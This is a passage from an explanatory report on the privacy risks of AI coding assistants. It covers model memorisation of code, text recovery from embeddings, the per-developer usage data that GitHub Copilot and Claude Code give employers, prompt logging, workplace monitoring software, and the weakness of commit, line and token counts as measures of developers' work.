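Another experiment produced far higher figures. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2, an open code model, on 1,000 passages of Java from its original training data. Each passage had 300 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the first 250, the largest version of the model reproduced the last 50 exactly in 54.9% of cases. But every passage had more than three duplicates in the training data, and repetition makes memorisation much more likely, so this figure is a poor guide to the share of all training code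 that the model could reproduce.

Their tests of fine-tuning are closer to the situation of a company that trains a model on its own repositories. The team trained StarCoder2 three times over on 20,000 Java files and checked what it could complete from openings of 100 tokens. The results for the largest version, with 15 billion parameters, show the effect of repetition:

| Copies of a passage in the fine-tuning data | Reproduced exactly before fine-tuning | Reproduced exactly after |
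|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Two | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| Three | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than three | 30.0% | 60.9% |

The left-hand results show that the model could already complete some passages before fine-tuning, either because Java is repetitive or because its earlier training included similar code. The increase is therefore a better guide to what fine-tuning added. For passages that occurred only once, it was about five percentage points.

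Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models leak more of their fine-tuning data, but their figures support this only for passages with more than three copies. For passages with one to three copies, the leakage rate rose most in the largest model, so a company shouldn't count on a bigger model to keep its code safer.

Company repositories contain plenty of repeated text, including licence notices, configuration and code copied between projects. In a set of passages that each occurred three times, the largest model reproduced 69% of licence notices, 55% of dictionaries and similar blocks of data, and 39% of ordinary code. The models had also memorised numerous names, email addresses and GitHub links. A developer named at the top of hundreds of files is therefore more exposed than one named in a single comment.

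Later training can weaken these traces without removing them. After fine-tuning, the largest model could complete 23.5% of the older passages, down from 54.9%.

Language models memorise an estimated 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). These figures are averages for particular models and methods, and the tests can miss memorised text that the chosen prompts don't elicit. The problem also extends beyond research models. Meeus and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, after finding that leading models could reproduce its reference solutions almost word for word. Those solutions were public, and public code tends to exist in many copies.

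The risk that a model will reproduce a private function is probably low if the function passes through a coding assistant only once. Someone would also have to prompt the model with a similar opening, which a stranger is unlikely to do by chance. The risk is higher for code that a whole team sends to the assistant every day. It is higher still inside a company with a fine-tuned model, because colleagues know how the files begin.

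### Recovering text from embeddings

A vendor that stores only embeddings may still hold enough to work out the original text. Similar texts have similar embeddings, which makes embeddings useful for search but also makes it possible to check a guess about the original. If the guess's embedding is almost identical to the stored one, the guess is probably close to the original text.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built a system to reconstruct text from its embedding. It guessed the text, then compared the guess's embedding with the target and revised the wording up to 50 times. It needed the stored embedding and access to the embedding model that had produced it. The system recovered 92% of 32-token passages, each roughly two dozen words, exactly.

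The researchers also tried it on short extracts from clinical notes in which false names had replaced those of real patients. The system reproduced only 26% of the extracts exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names, which matter more for privacy.

Exact recovery was much harder for longer passages. With an OpenAI embedding model, it succeeded for 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens and 8% of passages of about 81, though many of the words in the longer ones were still recovered. Cursor's old indexes stored an embedding for a whole function or class, often longer than any of these passages, so perfect recovery of the code would have been unlikely, but a distinctive name or comment might still have been recoverable.

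Later research made it more practical to recover text from embeddings. The 2023 method needed a separate system for each embedding model, trained on millions of examples. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that works on any embedding model without that training, and advises data owners to keep embeddings only in services they fully trust.

There is now some evidence on code. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the 2023 method to newer embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral and to one model from the original study. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. With OpenAI's model, the method recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. These instructions were ordinary chatbot requests about health, not medical records.

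Code was the hardest material to recover. Recovered text was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the original. Prose scored between 87.4 and 97.9, depending on the material and the model, while short pieces of Python, JavaScript and SQL scored between 47.1 and 67.7. This is moderately reassuring, but Elaasar and Lopes had trained the recovery system on passages from the web, and one trained on code might do better. They also tested only a line or two at a time and did not measure whether the system recovered names or passwords.

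Cursor has given two accounts of the risk, and the one on its security page fits the research better. In its forum reply to the worried user, Cursor described embeddings as numbers that "can't be turned back into source code". On the security page, which Willison quoted in May 2025, it acknowledged that researchers had reversed embeddings in some cases. It thought an attack on its own system would be "somewhat difficult", partly because the known methods needed access to the embedding model and worked on short texts.

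The risk of someone reconstructing code from embeddings matters less when the vendor also stores the code itself. GitHub already stores the code of the repositories it hosts, so an intruder who reached its servers would have little need to reconstruct it from embeddings. The risk matters more when a vendor presents embeddings as a way to avoid storing code.

### Why some developers distrust the promises

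Developers can rarely check for themselves what a vendor does with their code and prompts. In 2025, DORA, a Google research programme that studies how software teams work, interviewed eight development professionals for about 90 minutes each and asked what worried them about AI apart from its accuracy. Five feared that AI companies might train on their internal data and so leak it to outsiders (Storer, 2025, *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output*).

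Some of the five had enterprise licences whose terms ruled out such training. One participant didn't trust the promise because "it just depends on how you are wording, or rewording the terms". Eight interviews are too few to show how common this view is. GitHub later reworded its terms for individual subscribers, and a training setting that nobody had been able to switch on became one that was on by default. Its business customers kept their protection, so the change only partly supports the participant's suspicion.

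Storer replies that DORA believes providers of enterprise tools "act in good faith" to uphold their terms. DORA belongs to Google, which sells such a tool, so this is close to a vendor defending its own industry. Storer accepts that developers can hardly verify how a provider uses company data, and recommends that employers publish clear rules on acceptable use. Such rules would help a programmer who doesn't know whether she may paste company code into an assistant, but they would do less for the participant who knew what the vendor had promised and didn't believe it.

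## What can a manager see about an individual developer?

An employer can look up how each developer uses the assistant because vendors supply usage figures as part of the product. A contract that stops the vendor from training on the team's code can still allow this. Depending on what else the company has bought and switched on, it may also be able to read prompts and replies, match the usage figures to commits and tickets, or record activity on a developer's computer. Access is usually limited to administrators, so a team leader may have to ask one for a report or for a role with access.

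### Copilot's record of each user

GitHub publishes a full list of the fields in Copilot's usage reports. The per-user report has one record for each person, covering either one day or 28 days. Each record starts with the person's username, and most of the other fields are counts.

| Subject | What the record holds for each named person |
|---|---|
| Products | Whether the person used editor chat, agent mode, the command-line tool, the Copilot app, the cloud agent or code review |
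| Requests | Prompts sent, outputs generated, suggestions accepted |
| Code | Lines suggested, added and deleted |
| Sessions | For the command line and the app: sessions, requests, prompts, tokens sent and received |
| Cost | AI credits, the unit in which GitHub measures paid use |
| Breakdowns | Editor, feature, programming language and AI model |
| Partner agents | Jobs started with agents from other companies |
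| Adoption phase | A group that GitHub assigns from the person's recent use |

Some of these counts depend on small habits. The report counts an acceptance when a developer copies code from a chat reply with Copilot's Copy button, but not when she selects the same code and presses Ctrl+C.

The record leaves out the text of the prompts and the person's pull requests. It gives totals without a timeline, but it includes the time when GitHub last detected the person's editor version, which probably shows one moment when the editor was running.

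According to GitHub, enterprise owners, billing managers and organisation owners can read these reports, as can anyone with a custom role that includes the "View Copilot Metrics" permission. An enterprise is a company's overall account, which can contain several organisations. GitHub attributes a person's Copilot use to every organisation they belong to, wherever the activity took place, so the owner of one organisation can see figures that include work done for another. GitHub says on the same page that the figures still include people who also have a Copilot licence from an organisation outside the enterprise, which could matter to a contractor with two clients.

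The figures also omit Copilot Chat on GitHub's website and mobile app. Most of them depend on telemetry from the editor, which a network or a setting can block, so a developer can count as active and still show no lines of code.

### A year of additions

The reports covered much less when GitHub introduced them in October 2025. *Copilot usage metrics dashboard and API in public preview* describes figures on active users, use of agents, lines of code, and the languages and models people chose, all within code editors. The download already broke these figures down by user, but only enterprise administrators and billing managers could see them. The reports were off by default, except at companies that had joined an earlier private trial.

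GitHub then extended the reports to more of its products. Reports for single organisations start on 12 December 2025. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active Copilot coding agent users* (2026) describes a field, added in March 2026, that shows whether a person has used the coding agent, for instance by assigning it a ticket. Organisation administrators also gained access to each person's command-line sessions, requests and tokens. GitHub says this helps them plan costs and find developers who may need help.

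In June, GitHub began reporting cost per person, as announced in *AI credits consumed per user now in the Copilot usage metrics API* (2026). In August, *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (2026) extended the per-user reports to partners' agents, such as Claude and Codex. For the Copilot app, administrators could at first see only a company-wide total. GitHub saw this as a drawback because it showed that people used the app "but not who was using it", so it added the names.

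Companies can give Copilot their own skills (instructions for a particular kind of task), agents, commands, plugins and MCP servers. The reports used to group all of these under "other" or "custom". Since the latest addition, on 22 October, the per-user reports have given each one's name and listed up to 25 entries instead of five, according to GitHub's *Custom skills, agents, and MCP servers in usage metrics API* (2026). Administrators can now see which internal tools people use. GitHub advises them to review the names before sharing a report outside the company, presumably because a name can reveal a confidential project.

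A developer's numbers may also change because of how GitHub counts. On 2 July, 13 days after introducing credits per user, the company corrected how it attributed them. GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) adds that the command-line tool reports suggested lines only from version 1.0.57, and that versions between 1.0.57 and 1.0.64 may slightly undercount generated code. A developer could therefore seem to receive more suggestions after a routine update. GitHub recommends using the figures to follow trends and advises against using them for exact accounting.

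### Adoption phases

In May 2026 GitHub began sorting users into phases based on which Copilot features they use. Each day it reviews the previous 28 days, counts a person as "engaged" with a feature if they used it on at least two of those days, and assigns the highest phase they qualify for.

The lowest group is No Cohort, which the dashboard labels "Passive users". Developers reach Phase 1, "Code first", by engaging with inline completions or with edits that Copilot writes directly into files. They reach Phase 2, "Agent first", by using exactly one of the command-line tool, the cloud agent and Copilot's code review. They reach Phase 3, "Multi-agent", by using two of those tools or the separate Copilot app. Partner agents don't count towards any phase.

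Suppose Jonas, Ana's reviewer, asks Copilot questions in agent mode on 18 of the 28 days. He copies useful code out of the replies and types the rest himself, and he has inline completions turned off. On one day he lets Copilot edit a file. GitHub's rules would classify him like this:

| Jonas's use over 28 days | Phase |
|---|---|
| Questions on 18 days, and one day on which Copilot edits a file | No Cohort ("Passive") |
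| The same, with a second day on which Copilot edits a file | Phase 1 |
| The same, and Copilot automatically reviews his pull requests on two days | Phase 2 |
| The same, and he uses the command-line tool on two days | Phase 3 |

One more edit, perhaps to a single line, moves Jonas from "Passive" to "Code first". He can reach Phase 2 without doing anything new, because GitHub counts automatic reviews even when the developer ignores them. If his employer turned on automatic review for every repository, he would become "Agent first" by opening pull requests as usual.

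GitHub acknowledges that a "passive" user may use Copilot regularly, but someone who sees that label next to a name may not know this. A developer who uses Copilot on her first day back from four weeks' leave has only one active day in the window, so GitHub would also class her as passive, however much she used it before.

GitHub has also changed its descriptions of the phases. The launch announcement, *Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption*, counted agent mode in the editor towards Phase 1. The current documentation counts agent mode only if it produces edits, which is why Jonas's 18 days of questions don't count. GitHub may have changed the rule or only described it more precisely. Each classification has a version number so that the rules can change later.

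### Group figures and the names behind them

Copilot's dashboards, which administrators open on GitHub's website, show figures for groups of developers. The main one gives the number of active users, the share of suggestions they accept, and the languages and models they use. GitHub's *New Copilot usage metrics impact dashboard* describes another, which has a card for each phase. Each card shows the number of users, the average number of pull requests they merge in a month, how quickly they merge them, and their average lines of code per day.

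The impact dashboard also calculates an "adoption multiplier", the average number of pull requests merged by users in Phases 1 to 3 divided by the average for passive users. In GitHub's example, averages of 20 and 10 a month give a multiplier of two. A higher multiplier doesn't necessarily reflect better work, especially since automatic reviews can move people into Phase 2 just for opening pull requests. Administrators can also select a salary band and see the cost of Copilot as a percentage of a developer's pay. GitHub calculates this percentage for groups of phases and leaves it out of the downloads.

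The downloadable data still lists everyone by name. An administrator can combine the per-user report with a second report that lists each team's members, and produce a table for each team with a row for each member. GitHub leaves teams with fewer than five licensed users out of the second report. This protects them only a little, because the first report still lists them by name and a manager of four developers knows who they are.

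Averages can also describe one person. If a small organisation has only one developer in Phase 3, the "average" for that phase is that developer's own figure, and the card shows that the phase has one member. GitHub's documentation gives no minimum size for a phase.

### Claude's reports

Administrators of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can also see each user's sessions, lines of code added and removed, accepted edits, tokens, cost, commits and pull requests. Copilot's per-user report leaves out commits and pull requests. On 29 October 2026 Anthropic launched a beta service that lets a company's own software fetch token use and cost. Customers can group these figures by model, workspace or access key, and by the user behind each request, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

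*"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry* (2026), a post from the same month on the blog Tech Adventures in Business Central, complains that each developer's token total is enough for billing but useless for making decisions. The author had given a team shared plugins for Claude Code and wanted to know which ones people used. The built-in analytics could show that ten users had used plugins, but not which ones.

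Claude Code and Copilot can both get around this limit by sending usage data in a standard format called OpenTelemetry to a system the customer runs. In one such setup, a small program filters and hashes the data before storing it. An employer who wanted to know about individuals could set up that step differently, and so could learn more about its developers than the vendor's standard reports show.

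### Logs of prompts and replies

A manager can see from a count of prompts how often Ana asked for help. If the manager could also read the prompts, they would learn what she didn't know, and perhaps that she was asking late because her son was ill.

GitHub's ordinary audit log, a record of actions for administrators to review, doesn't include prompts developers send from their own machines. GitHub tells customers they need a custom solution to log those. Some companies have built one with hooks, which are small scripts that run when something happens in the command-line tool and send the event to the company's own logging service.

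Since July 2026, some enterprises have been able to get the text of developers' Copilot sessions directly from GitHub. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feature that gives them the prompts, the replies and the agent's tool use from editors including VS Code, Visual Studio and JetBrains products. Once an administrator switches it on, GitHub can stream the records to the company's security monitoring system, where the company decides how long to keep them and who may search them. GitHub limits the preview to enterprises that use its managed employee accounts or its service for keeping data in a chosen region.

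Tasks that developers hand to agents on GitHub leave a fuller record than questions typed into an editor. Each entry in the audit log identifies the person for whom the agent acted. GitHub explains that administrators can filter agent sessions by the user who started them and look back over 180 days of agent activity. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes a role that lets a company give staff other than the account's owners access to the logs and session activity.

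Microsoft keeps similar records for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its separate assistant for Word, Outlook and Teams. According to Microsoft, the audit logs in its compliance product, Purview, include the prompts users submit and the resources Copilot opened to answer them. A company that has already enabled auditing needs no further setup, and the logs last 180 days by default. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, cites Microsoft's documentation that the system also copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. He also quotes OpenAI's enterprise documentation, which lists "Work user prompts and agent responses" among the contents of its work logs.

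These records exist for security and legal compliance, and Illingworth knows of no proven case of an employer disciplining someone for what they typed into a company AI tool. But employers have searched other messages. After a single report of misuse at a BT contact centre in Dundee, BT reviewed three months of staff messages on Teams and dismissed two employees for gross misconduct. Both later won unfair dismissal claims and were awarded £26,396 and £31,553.

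### Adding commits, reviews and tickets

Engineering analytics programs combine the assistant's figures with the records a team already keeps. *GitHub Copilot Analytics*, a guide from Jellyfish, which sells this software, recommends Copilot's downloadable data to customers who want to add it to other engineering metrics. DX, a competitor, shows Copilot use by team. In its *GitHub Copilot adoption*, a manager can expand a team to see each contributor's activity, sort the table, choose the dates and export the result.

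Copilot's per-user report and GitHub's pull requests use the same usernames, so Ana's employer could match the two without collecting anything new about her. One row could then show how many prompts she sent that day, what they cost, how many lines Copilot added, that she opened the pull request at 23:10 and that Jonas asked for changes. Linking the existing ticket would also show how long the invoice bug had been open.

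GitHub's own reports don't break review times down by developer. Since September 2026 they have shown how long pull requests wait for a first review, how long the reviews last and how long merging takes after that. According to GitHub's *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (2026), the figures are for whole repositories, and the fields for author and reviewer contain only the word "human". But if a repository merges only one qualifying pull request in a day, the median for that day is that pull request's time, and anyone with access to the repository can look up whose it was.

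### Software that records the computer

Some employers also install monitoring software, often called bossware, which can track keystrokes, mouse clicks and other activity in any program. It could therefore record a developer reading documentation or thinking in front of an open file, even though neither produces a commit. Close to 78% of US employers use online monitoring tools, according to a 2025 ExpressVPN survey cited in Northeastern Global News' *Companies share workers’ information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (2026). ExpressVPN sells privacy software, so it has an interest in a high figure.

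*Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) examined where the data from such software goes. A team including researchers from Northeastern, Vanderbilt and the University of California, Berkeley tested nine products: Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. They created accounts for a boss and an employee on each one, used the desktop and mobile versions, and intercepted the network traffic with HTTP Toolkit. They then compared the companies receiving data with those named in the vendors' privacy policies and terms.

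All nine products sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses and employers, to outside companies. The researchers counted 121 cases, 76 involving managers' accounts and 45 involving ordinary workers' accounts. Recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. Sharing was much more common in web browsers (104 cases) than in mobile apps (39), and some cases occurred in both.

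The products also sent information about online activity, such as internet addresses, device details and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Each product contacted between 14 and 54 of them. The domains include those of advertising and social media companies, but also that of the payment company Stripe, so not all of them belong to advertisers or data brokers. Three products could track a worker's location at any time, even with the app in the background, and three could require motion-sensor data from the phone before letting someone clock in.

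The names and addresses matter because data brokers sell services that match an email address to other facts about a person. The researchers do not list screenshots or keystrokes among the shared data. Many of the nine products' customers are shops and restaurants, and none of the products is a coding assistant, so the findings apply to developers only where an employer makes them use this kind of software.

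Four vendors answered the researchers before publication. Hubstaff promised a reply, Time Doctor sent a message written by its chatbot, and the vendor When I Work asked the researchers to send the findings again. Deputy's chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale, wrote that using a network of trusted vendors was standard in the industry and that most of the information shared with those vendors could not be used to identify anyone.

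Hale went further in a statement to The Verge, reported by Feiner in *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses*, arguing that the researchers had confused marketing cookies on Deputy's public website with its secure app for employees. Stephanie Nguyen, who led the study, answered that they had followed the whole path a worker takes from the public page through the login, and that Deputy sent out names, email addresses and company names whenever anyone used the application. The two statements alone can't settle the dispute, but Nguyen's answer is based on recorded traffic, and Hale doesn't explain in her statement why that traffic would include names.

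Time Doctor told The Verge that it shares no activity records, screenshots or web usage with advertisers or data brokers. This denial does not cover names and email addresses, so it is compatible with much of what the researchers found. The company described the recipients as "documented sub-processors or standard marketing tools". Time Doctor and Hubstaff were the only vendors that published the names of companies receiving data, but the researchers found both lists incomplete.

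## Do the measurements show how well a developer works?

An employer with access to usage reports, pull requests and tickets can collect dozens of numbers about each developer. Most are accurate counts, but they may not show how well a developer works. This matters for privacy too, because an employer who learns little from a number has less reason to collect it.

Researchers call a measure valid if it tracks what it stands for. A valid measure of a developer's work should rise when the work improves and stay the same when she only splits it into smaller commits. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. A count of commits is almost perfectly reliable, because any two programs that read the same history will produce the same total, but it may still be a poor measure of the work.

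To test whether a measurement is valid, researchers need to compare it with a standard for good software work, but there is no agreed standard. Some use experts' opinions of the code, and others use published releases or the faults that reach customers. All of these can miss the help that one programmer gives another.

### Two developers

In an invented example, Lena and Marek work on the same team for a month. Lena merges 40 small changes. Marek merges six, deletes 3,000 lines of old code and reviews 50 changes by colleagues.

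| Measure over one month | Lena | Marek | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 40 | 6 | Lena |
| Commits | 55 | 18 | Lena |
| Lines added | 2,400 | 700 | Lena |
| Lines deleted | 400 | 3,000 | Marek |
| Lines added minus lines deleted | 2,000 | −2,300 | Lena |
| Lines added plus lines deleted | 2,800 | 3,700 | Marek |
| Colleagues' changes reviewed | 4 | 50 | Marek |
| AI tokens used, most first | 90 million | 12 million | Lena |
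| AI tokens per merged pull request, fewest first | 2.25 million | 2 million | Marek |

The ranking reverses depending on whether the employer subtracts deleted lines or adds them, even though the code is the same. Subtracting them gives Marek a negative total for the month.

The table can't show who did better work. Marek may have removed a module that caused a fault every week, or broken a report the finance department needed. Lena's 40 changes could be spelling corrections or things customers had asked for. Marek may also have approved the code in most of his 50 reviews without reading it.

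Their figures also depend on each other. If 30 of Marek's reviews were of Lena's pull requests, she could merge those changes partly because he had read them. If he stopped reviewing and wrote more code, his count would rise, but hers might fall, and the team could easily finish less.

### What the common counts track

A programmer decides how much work goes into a commit, so the same afternoon's work can produce one commit or ten. AI has further weakened the link between commits and finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers whose activity they could link to records of AI use. They matched comparable developers and examined how activity changed when people started using a new kind of tool.

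| Tools adopted so far | Cumulative rise in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Interactive coding agents as well | 140% |
| Autonomous coding agents as well | 180% |

With all three kinds of tool, the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (versions published for use) by 30%. If both the commit and release figures applied to one team, it would make more than twice as many commits per release as before. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which is low, so extra AI output can't easily replace that work. They also checked four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

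These averages suggest that an employer who compared a developer's commits before and after she started using an agent would probably overestimate how much more she was delivering. Because they are averages, they don't show whether the more productive person in a given office makes more commits.

Lines of code have a similar problem. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 152 million events that code editors logged over two years from 800 developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more, so a count of the lines they wrote would include some that did not last. The paper also cites earlier research in which developers later deleted about 18% of the AI-suggested code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%. JetBrains, which makes code editors and an AI assistant, took part in the study.

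Counts of commits and changed lines leave out the time developers spend reading code. A programmer who reads for two days and then corrects one character has produced one commit and one changed line. Sergeyuk and colleagues review an older study of one programming environment, in which developers spent about 70% of their time working out what existing code did.

Merged pull requests are a closer measure of finished work, because on many teams a colleague has to accept the change first. But a merge shows only that someone found the change acceptable at the time, and a fault may appear months later. Developers can also split one change into five pull requests, sometimes because small ones are easier to review.

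Token count, the number of pieces of text a model processes, is the weakest of the four measures of work. An agent that fixes a bug on the first attempt uses fewer tokens than one that fails repeatedly, so a developer who explains the problem badly may have a higher count.

### DORA and SPACE

The best-known measures of software delivery come from Google's DORA programme. The original four are how often a team deploys changes, how long a change takes to be deployed, what share of deployments cause a failure, and how quickly the team recovers from one. DORA later added the share of deployments that are unplanned and made to fix a fault users have encountered. The first two measures track speed and the next two track stability, so if a team rushes and causes more failures, the measures should show it.

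DORA intends these measures for one application or service at a time. It advises teams to compare themselves with their own past and warns against turning the numbers into goals. The measures would also make little sense for an individual. If a developer writes a change on Monday, waits until Wednesday for a review and then has to wait for another department that deploys only on Fridays, the four-day delay comes from how the organisation handles reviews and deployments.

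Nicole Forsgren, one of DORA's founders, published the SPACE framework with five colleagues in 2021. The letters stand for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Commits and pull requests count as activity, while Marek's reviews fall mainly under communication and collaboration. Forsgren and her colleagues recommend choosing measures from at least three of the five areas, including some based on developers' own views.

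"The SPACE of Developer Productivity" warns against using activity counts alone to judge a person or a team. It gives examples of measures for individuals, teams and whole systems, but advises organisations to report only anonymised results for groups. Developers may still find their own figures useful. The framework has no formula for combining its five areas into one score, so it doesn't provide a way to rank developers.

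Developers' own views also have limits. In the JetBrains study, 62 professionals who used AI reported higher productivity but little change in how they edited code or moved between tasks. Logs from a separate group of AI users showed considerable differences in both.

### The Stanford model and "ghost engineers"

A Stanford research group also rejects simple counts but believes a better model can score the code itself. Stanford's *Software Engineering Productivity Research* lists DORA's measures alongside lines of code and commit counts as poor gauges of engineering productivity. This criticism is partly misplaced, because DORA's measures describe how a service delivers changes and were never meant to assess an engineer's output.

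The group calibrated a model on experts' evaluations so that it could estimate, from the changes in the code, how a human reviewer would answer a set of questions. 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing* lists some of these questions, including how difficult a problem the commit solves, how many hours the code would take to write with full concentration, and how easy it would be to maintain. A presentation by Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Will AI Replace Software Engineers*, adds that the system then combines the model's estimates with Git's records to produce a measure of output and quality.

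*Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (Denisov-Blanch, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's estimates with those of experts. The correlation was 0.82 for coding time and 0.86 for implementation time. The second figure means that the model's estimates account for about three quarters of the variation in the experts' estimates. That is a strong result, although commits vary so much in size that a model could achieve part of this correlation by telling large changes from small ones. According to the later presentation, agreement has improved since the paper.

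However, the experts judged only commits, while an employer would use the scores to judge people. Random errors in a person's scores partly cancel out over a year, but the omission of other work does not, because hours spent reviewing, planning or helping customers add nothing to a total based on code. The comparison with experts therefore supports using the model to estimate the effort in a piece of code, but it does not show whether the total reflects a person's contribution.

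In late 2024 Yegor Denisov-Blanch, the paper's first author and lead presenter, announced on Twitter that about 9.5% of software engineers "do virtually nothing". He called them ghost engineers and defined them as people whose measured output was below 10% of the median engineer's. He based the claim on data from more than 50,000 engineers at hundreds of companies that had given the group access to their private repositories. He added that companies could save billions by laying such engineers off.

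Denisov-Blanch shared a few graphs on ghost engineers but no paper, and 404 Media noted at the time that the result had not been peer reviewed. Stanford's project now covers more than 600 organisations and 120,000 engineers, according to its page, but its list of publications still has no paper on the subject. People sometimes mistake the published comparison with experts for a paper on ghost engineers. ITPro's *Are ‘ghost engineers’ stunting productivity in software development*, for instance, discusses the comparison and the ghost engineer result as if they came from a single study.

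404 Media asked whether the algorithm might flag people whose contributions don't appear in code. Denisov-Blanch said he believed it controlled for this, and that companies had named employees to exclude because their jobs went beyond writing code. He said that when the model flags someone, the company looks into it discreetly. Sometimes the company replies that "they're fine", and the researchers can then exclude that person, but at other times it is very surprised.

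His answer shows that the researchers don't treat a low score as proof. It also means that the score has wrongly flagged some people, but he didn't say how many, and readers would need that number to judge the 9.5%. The companies also chose to take part, and the project accepts only those with at least 50 software engineers, so the percentage might not apply to other companies. A profile of Denisov-Blanch by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, now describes the estimate as specific to his methodology and sample.

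ITPro raised a different objection, citing surveys of burnout and reports that 23% of developers work overtime on at least ten days a month. These findings don't refute the claim, because a tenth of engineers could do very little while many others work too much. Denisov-Blanch himself argued that engineers who do very little burden the others.

Software that scores code may also give the same code different scores on repeated runs. In another study from Stanford's publication list, researchers gave four language models the same 70 Java commits and repeated each prompt five times, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. The assessments still varied, to different degrees for different models, and the researchers urge caution about using them for real decisions. They tested general-purpose language models, not the group's own scoring model.

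Navigara, which sells such measurements, studied 699 engineers at six technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. Its *Engineering performance, measured quarterly* (2026) reports that performance per engineer rose 130% in a year. But when Navigara scored the same quarters again, it could not distinguish its quarterly ranking from noise. This should worry anyone who wants to rank individuals every quarter, since one person's score rests on far fewer commits than a company's.

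Denisov-Blanch told 404 Media that tracking keystrokes creates distrust and that he was "trying to not do surveillance". He also imagined a future in which employers reward or lay off engineers based on performance, much as they do salespeople. His model scores work rather than mouse activity, but that may not reassure someone whose job depends on the score.

### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

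In 2026, employees at two of the largest technology companies were ranked by their AI use. Huxiu's *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, draws on Western press reports to describe the ranking at Meta. An employee built it and named it "Claudeonomics". It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the 250 who used the most tokens and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend".

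The board recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for about 281 billion, or roughly 108,000 tokens a second, day and night. Nobody could read even a small fraction of that, so the figure mostly shows how much text software was processing in that person's name. At $5 per million tokens, Huxiu puts the theoretical value of the top user's tokens at more than $1.4 million, though what Meta paid is not public.

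Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had encouraged heavy token use. He described an engineer who spent as much on tokens as he earned and produced five to ten times as much in return, and he saw no reason for a limit. If that is accurate, this engineer's heavy use was worth the money, but one example can't show that other people's was. Neither Bosworth nor Mark Zuckerberg made the leaderboard's top 250. The leaderboard closed two days after the press revealed it. Huxiu describes no specific cheating at Meta.

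Staff can raise an activity score by doing unnecessary work. Kirorank, an internal ranking at Amazon, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI development platform. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some employees set autonomous agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, which staff called "tokenmaxxing", and Amazon had to pay for the computing. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked people not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and the company shut the ranking down.

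Reports differ on whether this happened in May or June, and on how official the ranking was. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) describes the ranking as the company's own initiative, launched after Amazon set a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI every week. Amazon called it a beta dashboard that had never been a formal or approved tool. Either way, the weekly target gave staff reason to take the ranking seriously.

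The episode is a clear case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. Developers who aren't ranked by token use have little reason to use tokens except to get something done, so heavy use may well go together with a lot of work. A ranking gives them a reason to raise the count itself, and running a pointless agent overnight is a much easier way to do that than building something useful. The relationship between tokens and work then no longer holds, even though the count is still accurate.

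The law applies even when developers are honest. If Marek's employer rewarded merged pull requests, he could respond by reviewing less and splitting his work into smaller pieces.

### Amazon's October guidance

Amazon discussed such figures in a memo to its engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) made public on 27 October in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Amazon prefers to judge people by long-term outcomes but admits that these arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends, so it has sometimes used token counts, adoption of AI tools, code changes and reviews instead. It calls these metrics "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warns that making them targets could raise costs and encourage needlessly complex code.

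The memo then defends the metrics, saying that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that Amazon expects this to continue for some time. As evidence, it says that the teams that have most embraced AI deliver more, and that teams and individuals who neither adopt AI nor raise their output metrics are falling behind.

Outsiders can't check the correlation because it rests on Amazon's internal data. Even a real correlation could mislead, since the strongest teams may have adopted AI first. The second reason would be nearly circular if Amazon partly uses the same output metrics to judge who is "falling behind." Kirorank had already shown how quickly a correlation can weaken once people know someone is watching the number.

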